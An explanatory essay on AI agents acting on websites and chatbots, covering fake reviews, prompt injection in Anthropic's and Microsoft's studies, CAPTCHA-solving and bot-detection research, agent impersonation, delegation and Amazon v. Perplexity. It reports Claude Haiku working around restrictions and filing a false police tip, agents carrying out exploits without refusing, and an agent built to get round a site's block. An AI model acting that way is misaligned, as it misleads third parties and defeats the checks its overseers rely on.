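A shopper who reads reviews can become suspicious of them, but when an agent does the shopping, a fake review can influence a purchase that the user never looks at closely. The simplest way is by raising the average rating. Suppose a kettle has 40 honest reviews averaging 3.8 stars, and its seller adds 20 fake five-star reviews. The average rises to 4.2. A person might hardly notice the difference, but an agent told to consider only products with at least four stars will now include the kettle instead of rejecting it.

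A seller's text can also manipulate agents. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which agents bought meals and home repairs for customers while one business tried to manipulate the agents. Familiar advertising tricks, such as false claims of many satisfied customers, drew extra payments from two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. When the business used prompt injection instead, those two models and GPT-4o sent it all their payments. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every trick.

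All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the manipulative text came from the business's own description. The same sentence could appear in a review, where it might be more persuasive because it seems to come from a customer. The shop's chatbot can spread it further if it draws on customer reviews, as some of the chatbots Kaya and colleagues tested did. An agent that never opens the review page may then still get the fake opinion, presented as the shop's own.

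An agent could protect its user by giving less weight to a sudden run of five-star reviews, or by checking ratings on more than one site. It could also check how many people had returned the kettle, if the shop shares that number. Returns are a better signal than stars because a faker has to pay for the product each time.

### A tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, discloses incidents of this kind, in which Claude acted on real websites during the company's tests and internal work. In most of them, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

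The police site marked the tip as spam, according to Fortune's October 2026 article. Philadelphia's police were still angry, and called the two months it took Anthropic to find and report the tip "unacceptable".

The tip was false in the same way as a fake play. A form for tips about a murder is useful because the police can assume that someone saw or heard something, and here no one had. But this case lacks the features that made Smith's easy to judge. The company didn't want the tip sent and had nothing to gain from it, there were no invented subscribers or royalties to trace, and a single submission doesn't show up in any count of traffic.

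One false tip can also do more harm than one false play. A play takes a fraction of a cent from a pool, whereas a plausible tip can send a detective to interview the wrong person. The Philadelphia tip apparently wasn't plausible enough to get that far, but a better model might have written one that was, and the spam filter might not have caught it.

The obvious remedies would also shut out real witnesses. Police tip lines often accept anonymous reports because people who know something about a murder may be afraid to give their names. A form that demanded proof of identity would stop most programs, but also some of the witnesses the police most want to hear from. A ban on all software would also block real reports, since a frightened witness with poor English might reasonably ask an agent to translate and submit an account.

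Anthropic was better placed to prevent this. A test that lets a model fill in forms can run on copies of websites, where a false report reaches nobody. If the test needs the real internet, the software around the model can block submissions and allow only reading. Anthropic has suspended live access, a blunter measure that protects the police from its tests but not from a customer's agent with a browser and a badly worded task.

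### Signals and chatbots compared

Banning all programs makes more sense for a streaming service than for a chatbot. If a streaming service could refuse every play that no one is listening to, listeners would lose nothing. A parcel carrier that refused every program would turn away Ana Silva's agent, which is asking on behalf of a real customer who needs an answer. The carrier gains nothing from making Ana type the question herself.

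Streaming services pay royalties some time after the plays, so they can remove fake plays before paying anyone, as Deezer does. A chatbot operator can't do this with inference, because it has already paid for the answer by the time it notices the caller, but it can delay refunds. A shop that waits a day before sending the money can review all the day's refunds together, and a payment that seemed reasonable alone may look odd next to 40 others going to the same card.

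That card plays the same role as Smith's royalty account. However many conversations, orders or customer names someone uses, the refunds have to go to a card, and the operator can limit refunds per card. Free answers leave no such trail, since someone who collects them through an adapter needs no account in their own name and can spread the requests as thinly as Smith spread his plays.

Many chatbots also ask for a rating at the end of a conversation, and some log complaints that a company later counts. Suppose a carrier's chatbot records each report that a driver never turned up, and the carrier cuts a driver's bonus after ten reports in a month. An agent that complains about one missing parcel and keeps starting new conversations until it gets an answer could produce all ten reports without lying, for a user who only wants the parcel. The driver would lose the bonus and, like the musicians,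 might never learn why. The carrier can avoid this by counting all complaints about the same parcel as one.

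## Telling people, agents and impostors apart

A parcel carrier that wants its chatbot to answer Ana Silva's agent, but not a script that sends 10,000 messages, has to tell the two apart. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that companies are losing the power to keep programs out of services built for people. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent can do anything that a person can do at a screen.
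2. A company that wants human customers has to keep its website usable by people.
3. So a company can no longer keep programs out by refusing to offer an API, because an agent can use the website instead.

The conclusion also requires that the company can't cheaply tell agents from people, a premise Marro and Torr don't state. If it could, it would serve the people and refuse the agents. Marro and Torr do point out that AI is getting better at CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, but companies have other ways to recognise a program. The company also loses any customers it turns away by mistake, which adds to the cost of telling agents from people.

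### The case for letting agents in

Marro and Torr welcome the change. A photo service with many users has a reason to make leaving difficult, since people who can't take their photos with them tend to stay. An agent could copy ten years of photos to a competitor overnight without the old service's help. Small charities and local councils could connect old computer systems without paying for custom software. Someone who wants quotes from eight insurers could send an agent to each insurer's chatbot.

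One objection is that agents cost a company money, because they use its servers, ignore its adverts and may let their users avoid a paid API. Marro and Torr accept this and want agents to face the same billing and usage limits as human developers. But a company can bill only the agents it can recognise, so this works only for agents that identify themselves.

Agents are also less reliable than an API. They may misread a page after a small redesign, or leave out a field without reporting an error. Users could swap one kind of lock-in for another if a popular agent favours businesses that have deals with its developer. Marro and Torr consider these problems solvable, but their position paper doesn't measure the benefits against the risks.

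Some people would rather have legislators require open APIs. Marro and Torr reply that regulation is slow and that agents can help users in the meantime. US court rulings have so far been fairly favorable to agents. A March 2026 ruling temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. In the court's view, the user accesses the site through the agent. The court left its decision in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

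When Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the ruling dealt only with a temporary ban and one kind of law, and it doesn't oblige a shop to serve an agent that it recognises. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

### Three separate questions

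An operator may want to know whether a caller is a program, whose program it is, and whether it is behaving badly. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, since Ana's agent is a program that behaves well and a fraudster may be a person typing by hand. The common ways to recognize callers mostly address the first two questions, and each gives weaker evidence than it may seem to.

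| Method | What it establishes | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle | Is it a program? |
| Browser and behaviour analysis | The visit resembles earlier visits by people or by a known program | Is it a program, and which one? |
| Network address | Which network the request came through | Whose program is it? (weakly) |
| Declared name | What the sender chose to write | Whose program is it? (only if honest) |
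| Signed request | The sender holds a particular service's secret key | Whose program is it? |
| Proof of personhood | A person obtained a credential at some point | Is there a person behind it? |

### What a solved puzzle proves

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, had eight models solve ten types of CAPTCHA on web pages built for the test. The three best on plain pages had these success rates:

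| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Page with distracting content | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder puzzles (five types) | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Solving process also checked (eight types) | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

All three read distorted text, the classic CAPTCHA, without a mistake. In the last row, the model also had to produce a plausible series of clicks and drags. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88% of the same eight types when only the answer counted, so the extra check stopped most of its correct answers. These models date from early 2026 and have successors, so current agents probably do better.

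Some agents already get past the bot defences that real websites use. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up test sites with different defences and sent six agents to fill in a form. The defences included two CAPTCHA products and the free tools of Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence. A CAPTCHA from Prosopo stopped most of the other agents.

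One defence, called proof of work, makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page opens. It stopped simple scripts, but all six agents passed because they run a real browser. Proof of work makes mass visits require more computing, but it can't show that a person is present.

Designers can still make puzzles that people find easier than current models do. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people passed 98.8% of the time on the first try and the tested agents mostly failed. But an agent that fails can often try again. *COGNITION* (2025) reports that models solved 42.3% of puzzles on the first attempt, averaged across models and puzzle types. If a model solves one type 60% of the time, it has a 94% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. On the hardest types, models succeeded less than 20% of the time, which gives them less than a 49% chance over three attempts.

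An attacker can also pay people to solve the puzzles. Fayolle and colleagues describe "CAPTCHA farms", where low-paid workers solve them for bots. The CAPTCHA works as designed, because a person solved it, but the visitor is still a program.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous agent running on Claude. The sender said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 without forging documents, defeating identity checks or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. According to the email, identity checks blocked it "zero times in twenty hours" because CAPTCHAs, the poor reputation of its network address and account-age rules had stopped it first.

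This is one sender's account of one day, so it illustrates the obstacles but doesn't measure them. It also isn't evidence that identity checks are weak, because the agent apparently never reached one. The sender's more useful complaint is that websites refused the agent in the same way whether or not it declared itself, which, if true, means an honest agent gains nothing by doing so.

Schneier published a second email, also supposedly from an agent, about sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. Of 257 forums that required an application, eight had put an instruction for bots in the form, such as a sum to answer. People ignore the sum, so an answer reveals a bot. This is prompt injection used as a defence, and it catches only models that still follow such instructions.

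### How agents type and click

A website can also look at how a visitor uses the page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students who booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. The students moved the mouse across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Some agents filled in a whole text field at once, and others typed much faster and more evenly than people.

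The researchers trained a classifier to recognise each agent and the students from their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. It scored 0.999, where 1 means no errors. When they tested it on a task left out of its training, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of those errors may have been mistaking one agent for another, which matters less to an operator who only wants to know whether a visitor is a program. Adding browser details, such as screen size and fonts, raised the score to at least 0.93.

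Of the seven agents on the same site, Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only Manus. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the tools probably blocked it because it had identified itself.

Part of the trouble may be that older detectors classify visitors only as humans or bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such classifiers, and three of them misclassified between 30% and 39% of agents as humans. When they added "agent" as a third category, their classifiers detected every agent.

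The classifiers may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart, because the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, read pages and scrolled. All the agent visits also came from Claude operating Chrome through the same automation software. That software, not the model, produced the signs that identified Claude, so an agent that controls its browser differently might not show them.

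Fayolle and colleagues used technical details instead of behaviour. They trained a classifier to name the tool behind each visit, or to recognise a person, and it was right this often:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Details of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

"Stealth" settings, which are supposed to hide an agent, often made it easier to detect because the false browser details contradicted each other. But all the human visits came from the researchers' two laptops, and the public uses far more varied equipment.

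On this evidence, the premise missing from Marro and Torr's argument was false for ordinary agents in the first half of 2026. A website that collected enough information could tell them apart from people, although common free tools often didn't. This may not last, because Wang and colleagues found no sign that the agents were trying to hide by default, and they expect an arms race as agents learn to behave more like people.

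Callers are also harder to recognise on a chatbot than across a whole website. Most adapters send requests directly to the server without opening the page, so the operator has no typing or clicking to observe. An operator can require each request to carry fresh evidence from the page, as Vercel's checks do. But the combined classifier in *FP-Agent* needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy, and by then the operator may have paid for several answers.

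### Names that anyone can use

Most programs send a name with each request, in a line called the user agent. The sender can write anything there, including the name of an ordinary browser or someone else's agent.

Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned an error. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) identifies this as credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The fake agent's visits were about one and a half times the total that Cequence, the security company behind the findings, counted from real agents across five industries that week. Another attacker posed as 32 different AI bots, according to Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation*.

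A website that trusted the declared name might have let the attackers in, mistaking them for a customer's agent. Blocking the name would have stopped them, at least until they switched to another, but it would also have turned away the real agent's users.

Cequence also found what appears to be a real agent posing as a person. In September a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, and the next day a new stream of automated traffic reached a telecom carrier. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed a second identity check, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts. All of them identified themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

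A browser update revealed that these visitors were programs. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but this traffic switched almost completely in about 48 hours, as if one company were updating all the browsers. The timing of the launch suggests which company, though it isn't proof. The carrier had a good idea whose programs they were and saw no malice, so it let them continue under monitoring.

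The marketplace could judge visitors by their behaviour without knowing whether they were people or programs. A visitor who opens only the sign-in page and fails every login is acting maliciously either way. At another company, Cequence blocked 3.5 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic looked too human to trigger ordinary bot detection. A chatbot operator has a harder job, because a dishonest refund request doesn't produce an error as a failed login does.

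Cequence sells bot detection, as do most companies that publish figures on automated traffic. Akamai, another such company, reported that bot activity aimed at Asia-Pacific commerce rose 63% in 2025, according to *Your business chatbot might be talking to more than just customers* (Gupta, 2026). The increase may be real, but "bot activity" can include search engine crawlers as well as attacks.

Estimates of bots' share of web traffic also vary. Fayolle and colleagues cite a range of 30% to 50%, while Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, gives 57.4% of requests. Figures can also change meaning when people repeat them. *FP-Agent* cites Cloudflare's 38.7% figure once as the share of the top million websites that AI bots visited and once as their share of all web traffic. The second version is almost certainly a mistake, since the same paper reports that AI bots made up 8.7% of traffic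 to web pages a year later.

### Addresses and signatures

To check a declared name, a website can compare the request's network address with a list that the agent's company publishes. This works for some cloud services but not for an agent on Ana's laptop, which uses her home connection. Some cloud agents also route their traffic through home connections. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, 88% of ChatGPT Agent's visits came from hosting companies' addresses, compared with 1% of visits from another cloud agent, Skyvern. Address lists also go out of date. Gowrie's *Web-Bot-Auth*, a presentation about how Vercel verifies more than 100 bots, cites frequent changes to address ranges as a problem.

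A protocol called Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures instead. The agent's company keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its own website. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the receiving site checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. At the marketplace, this would have exposed the fake agent, as long as the real one signed all its requests.

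Few agents sign their requests yet. ChatGPT Agent sent signatures in tests by Fayolle and colleagues. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026, but that most still had no signature. A website therefore can't treat every unsigned request under Muse's name as fake.

Signing is also voluntary, and developers have little reason to have their agents sign requests if websites then block them. Manus identified itself in the *FP-Agent* test and was the only agent that Cloudflare's tools fully stopped. Signatures will spread faster if websites offer signed agents some benefit.

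A website can try to identify unsigned agents from their behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) does this by combining traffic patterns, connection details and actions on the page. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) also identifies the model inside an agent, using its clicks and timing. A random guess among the 14 possible models would be right about 7% of the time, and the paper's classifier scored between 45% and 96%, depending on the model and the task. The classifier did little better than chance when the same models ran in agent software it hadn't seen in training.

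Identifying the model behind an agent doesn't reveal whose agent it is, because thousands of people may use the same model. It may also help attackers more than honest operators. A hostile website that knows which model is visiting can choose an injected instruction that has worked on that model before.

### The person behind a signature

A signature identifies the company that runs an agent but not the customer who sent it. If 10,000 people use the same cloud agent and one of them tries to cheat a shop, all 10,000 have the same signature, so the shop may have to either block them all or put up with the cheat. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this loss of information about users.

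One response is a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one user of a shared agent. According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), the code lets a website block that user and keep serving the others. The website doesn't need to know the user's name.

The code can still harm privacy, depending on how the agent's company creates it. If Ana's agent gave the same code to her pharmacy, her bank and a parcel carrier, the three could combine their records of her. A different code for each site would prevent that, but then a shop couldn't use the code to recognise someone banned by another shop. Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after engineers discussed the subject at an internet standards meeting in San Francisco.

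Behaviour analysis raises a privacy problem. To decide whether Ana is a person, a website has to record how she types, scrolls and moves her mouse, even if she only wants to know its opening hours. A signed request avoids this, because the site can check the signature instead.

### Proof of personhood

Another approach replaces the puzzle with a credential. An issuer checks once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, perhaps by looking at an identity document. The holder can later show a website that the credential is valid without giving a name. Some existing systems verify the device rather than the person, and Fayolle and colleagues expect future defences to rely more on such signals.

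A credential can't show who is using it. Ana could let her agent use hers, and someone short of money could sell theirs. Credentials are more useful for limiting how many accounts one person can open. If each of Michael Smith's 10,000 streaming accounts had required a different person's credential, he would have needed 10,000 people willing to lend him theirs.

A chatbot operator could use credentials the same way, for example by allowing 20 free answers a day per credential. It would then matter much less whether Ana or her agent asked the questions. But requiring a credential is excessive when someone only wants to know when a restaurant opens, and anyone without the right document or device would get no answers. The issuer could also shut someone out of many websites at once.

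### People who look like programs

People who dictate text may fill a whole field at once, and people who use a screen reader, which reads a page aloud, may navigate with the keyboard and never touch the mouse. Both groups can look like the agents in *FP-Agent*.

A detector's average error rate may hide this. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers and its detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 100 people. If those 100 are all the customers who use assistive software, the detector is 99% accurate on people but shuts out every disabled customer who relies on that software. The human data in these experiments came from undergraduates, the researchers' own laptops and people solving CAPTCHAs, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their students don't represent everyone who uses the web.

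CAPTCHAs can exclude people too, since a blind person can't drag a puzzle piece into a gap they can't see. Marro and Torr warn that websites may respond to better agents with even less accessible puzzles. Some people use an agent as assistive software, because it can operate badly designed pages that their screen reader can't. A website that blocks all agents shuts out these customers as well as scrapers.

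An operator can reduce the harm from such mistakes by asking for more evidence only when a request could cause damage. A chatbot can give opening hours to anyone, up to a usage limit, but ask for confirmation before it changes a delivery address. Customers should be able to choose how to confirm, for example by phone or email, so that nobody has to solve a picture puzzle.

In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) recommends that services check whatever evidence an agent provides and also limit what any caller can do, with spending caps, fresh confirmations and ways to undo a mistake. Some agents will work inside a customer's logged-in browser, where the service may not be able to tell them from the customer. A $50 cap on refunds without review applies equally to Ana, her agent and a thief with her password, so the shop doesn't need to know which of them is asking.

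## Official access for agents

A $50 cap on refunds limits the damage from a thief who has Ana Silva's password, but it also restricts Ana. If her agent had its own credential, the shop could cap the agent's refunds without capping hers. In this arrangement, called delegation, a person gives an agent limited power to act for them, and the service can check the limits.

Without delegation, Ana has to give the agent her password. The agent's login then looks ordinary to the service, and the agent can do whatever Ana can, including changing the password. To stop the agent later, she has to change the password.

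Many services already support OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf. Ana logs in on the carrier's own page, which lists the permissions the agent wants. If she agrees, the carrier gives the agent a token, a string of characters that stands for those permissions. The token might let the agent track parcels for a month but not redirect them, and Ana can cancel it without changing her password.

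A token that lets the agent redirect parcels doesn't show whether Ana wants this one redirected today. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a token also works with only one service. It therefore can't link what an agent does at a shop to what the same agent does at a bank.

### A separate entrance

Chan and colleagues propose that services give agents a channel separate from other traffic. This could be a dedicated software interface or, at the network level, a block of internet addresses reserved for agents. Card companies and some hospitals already isolate their most sensitive traffic in a similar way.

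A separate channel for agents would help most in an emergency. If malicious text were spreading from one agent to the next like a computer worm, a carrier could close the channel for an hour while people kept using the chat window. The carrier could also require every agent in the channel to identify itself, which is hard to do in a window that people use too, and could set rules for undoing orders that an agent placed by mistake.

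An interface made for agents also has fewer places to hide an instruction than a web page, where text can be invisible to people but readable by a model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection is still possible, since the interface may return text.

A service might admit only agents with a certificate, such as one stating that a person reviews the agent's actions. But a certificate is reliable only if its issuer checks what it certifies. TrustARC often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which websites with a TrustARC certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one, perhaps because the certificate was most useful to sites with the most to hide.

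The main limit of an agent channel is that it affects only the agents that use it. If half of all agents keep using the chat window, the worm can still spread there. Ordinary programs might also use the channel, but Chan and colleagues consider this a less serious problem because the same rules would apply to them.

When they wrote, agents had trouble with web pages, so a simpler interface alone would have attracted them. They warned that agents might soon overcome this, and tests by Fayolle and colleagues showed that some now have. A service therefore needs to offer agents more, such as faster answers and higher usage limits in the agent channel. It can also tighten the limits on the human side, since a person typing into a chat window would hardly notice a limit of one message every five seconds.

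### Old flaws behind a new interface

A new agent channel usually connects to the same back end as the website, with the same flaws. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) measured how many known attacks on websites still work when the attacker goes through an agent and an official interface. The attacker in their study is a user who already knows about the flaw and tells an agent to exploit it.

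The researchers collected 44 documented vulnerabilities from 12 families of web applications, including the shop software PrestaShop, WordPress plugins and practice applications for security training. They confirmed that each attack worked through the application's original interface. They built interfaces for agents based on ordinary tasks, without looking at the vulnerabilities, so that they could not design the interfaces to avoid them. They then tried each attack twice more, first with a script that called the new interface directly and then with an agent that used it.

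The agent had five attempts at each request and needed to succeed only once. The researchers checked the result in the application, for example by looking for a credit on the customer's account, so the agent couldn't pass just by claiming success. They also measured how many of 50 legitimate tasks each interface supported and how often the agent completed them.

The first of three interface designs gave the agent a tool for each documented back-end operation, with its original settings. The second had a tool for each business task, such as placing an order, and accepted only the details that the task needs. The third accepted a request in plain language. A model on the server matched the request to a known task, filled in a short form and discarded everything else. The table shows the results with Claude Code.

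| Interface | Attacks that still worked, of 44 | Legitimate tasks supported, of 50 | Legitimate attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for each operation | 42 (95%) | 46 (92%) | 89% |
| A tool for each business task | 40 (91%) | 42 (84%) | 82% |
| Plain-language requests | 17 (39%) | 23 (46%) | 41% |

Much of the plain-language interface's safety came from doing less. Compared with the interface built around business tasks, it stopped 23 of the 40 remaining attacks but also dropped 19 of the 42 legitimate tasks.

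Some of the protection applied even to tasks that every interface supported. All three interfaces supported the same 21 tasks, and 17 of the attacks corresponded to those tasks. Sixteen of these attacks worked with a tool for each operation, 15 with a tool for each business task and nine with plain-language requests. In most of the cases that the plain-language interface stopped, the server found the right task but the form had no field for the malicious value. An interface can therefore keep supporting a task and block some attacks by accepting fewer kinds of input.

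The choice of agent made little difference to how many attacks were carried out. With the interface built around business tasks, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol each carried out 40 of the 44 attacks, and Grok Build running Grok 4.7 carried out 38. Grok Build fell two short because it made malformed calls or gave up partway. It also completed fewer legitimate attempts, 76% against 82% for Claude Code and 83% for Codex.

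Refusals never caused an attack to fail on every attempt, even when the request stated the malicious goal. The agents ran with their makers' default instructions. The test software approved every action because, in these attacks, the user who would normally do so is the attacker. Stricter instructions might change the result, but attackers can choose which agent to use, so a shop can't rely on a caller's agent to refuse.

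In one case the agent made the attack easier by filling in missing steps, as it would for an honest customer with a vague request. A practice application had a flaw that let customers get a refund without returning the item. The attacker's request described only the final step, which did nothing by itself. The agent first looked up the order and opened a return, and the refund arrived.

Yang and Hu designed the interfaces themselves and chose their flaws, so 91% is not an estimate for real services. They also changed only one factor at a time, and another agent might do better or worse with plain-language requests.

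The study may understate one danger, because it included only attacks that already worked through the original interface. A new channel can also expose flaws that the website hid. Suppose a shop's page shows a refund button only after the warehouse has received the return, but the server never checks that it has arrived. Few customers would discover the flaw. If the shop then gives agents a refund tool that uses the same server, an agent can call it before the return arrives. ServiceNow's trouble began in a similar way, when it extended an old chat interface to outside agents. Checking for the return on the server fixes the flaw for both the button and the tool.

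### Buying a kettle for at most $60

Companies have published several protocols for official access, each covering a different part of a transaction. Yang and Hu provided all their interfaces through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools. Agent2Agent, the protocol in Unit 42's demonstrations, carries messages between agents. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol connects ChatGPT with shops' catalogues, and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol covers finding products and checking out.

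For payments, a service can ask for a mandate, which is a signed record of what the user has authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses mandates. For example, Ana could tell her agent to buy a kettle for at most $60, including delivery, and sign a mandate for that amount.

| Step | What the protocols can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches the shop's catalogue through a tool | Which tools exist and what details each accepts | Whether the price is current and the reviews are real |
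| It asks the shop's agent about delivery by Friday | How to send the question and receive the answer | Whether the answer is true or contains an injected instruction |
| It presents the mandate and pays | That Ana signed it, and that the total is within $60 | Whether this is the kettle Ana would have chosen |
| The kettle arrives broken | What Ana authorised and what the shop charged | Who pays for the return |

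If the kettle costs $54 and delivery costs $8, the payment company can refuse the $62 charge because it exceeds Ana's $60 limit, even if a hostile shop has deceived the agent. But the shop could charge $59 for a kettle worth $20, and the payment would go through. The limit caps Ana's loss at $60 but doesn't help the agent judge whether a purchase is good value. It also has to apply to the combined total of all purchases made under the mandate. If the agent presents the mandate to two shops at the same time, each sees a $54 purchase within a $60 limit, and Ana has spent $108. To prevent this, someone who sees both payments, such as her card company, has to mark the mandate as used.

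The signature is evidence of Ana's wishes only if the agent can't produce it alone. An agent with access to her signing key could sign a $600 mandate without her approval. Keeping the key on her phone and requiring her to confirm each signature herself would prevent this, as long as the screen shows the real amount.

### Agents inside bank accounts

Many agents still log in with their users' passwords. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that major US banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts. The customers had usually agreed and supplied their login details, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. According to unnamed sources, some agents had also phoned call centres or seemed to act without instructions from their users.

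Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, according to the same sources, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both can be true, because an agent that a customer has let in may break the bank's rules without being rogue. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases customers had given an agent their password.

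The article gives no figures for agents, accounts or losses, so it is better evidence of what worries the banks than of harm to their customers. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell whether a user has authorised an agent. That also makes the reports of agents acting independently hard to judge. A transfer that seems to a bank to be the agent's own decision may follow an instruction the customer typed into an app the bank can't see.

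Most banks allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it. With this access, an agent can see balances and transactions but can't move money. Budgeting programs such as Quicken already have it. Read-only access would be enough for an agent that warns Ana about an unusual charge, but not for one that pays her electricity bill. To pay the bill, the agent would need either a limited permission to make payments or Ana's password. If her bank offers only read-only access, she would have to give the agent her password.

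### Amazon v. Perplexity

The court case that has gone furthest is Amazon's against Perplexity, over shopping by the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon put up a technical barrier against the agent on 19 August 2025. According to Amazon's complaint, as quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version that got round it within 24 hours. Amazon sued that November and won a temporary ban in March 2026, which the Ninth Circuit lifted in August.

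The appeal depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon as any browser does. When the user asks for an item, the agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that, on this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool.

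According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing in June that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. The judges noted that a ruling for Amazon could expose customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is also a criminal law. Courts resolve ambiguities in the Act in favour of the accused.

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Its opinion covers only the federal hacking law and California's equivalent, and leaves Amazon free to bring other claims. The outcome might also be different for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts the shop from there. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents use. Developers who follow this advice will build agents that work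 inside the customer's browser, which are among the hardest for a shop to tell from the customer.

Amazon asked the appeals court to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, in the latest ruling, so the August decision stands while the main case continues in the lower court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the August reasoning may no longer fit the facts.

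Amazon had also started to block Muse, Meta's agent, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. The dispute is therefore partly between Amazon and its own customers, who accepted the conditions.

### Who gets to decide

Amazon argues that website owners should decide which agents may access their sites. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". In its request for a rehearing, summarised by MLex (2026), Amazon warned of "potentially destructive AI agents" and argued that website owners are best placed to guard against them.

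Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and collects data from their accounts. Meta replies that Muse can use passwords without seeing them because they are kept in secure storage. This may keep a tricked model from revealing a password, but it doesn't stop the model from misusing an account once it has logged in.

Liability is another reason for services to be cautious. Suppose an agent uses Ana's password and sends $900 to the wrong person. The bank's records show a valid login, so the bank can't tell whether Ana made a mistake, the agent misunderstood her or a thief logged in. Ana may find it just as hard to prove her side. With delegation, the records would show which credential was used to send the money and what it was allowed to do, which would help whichever of them was in the right.

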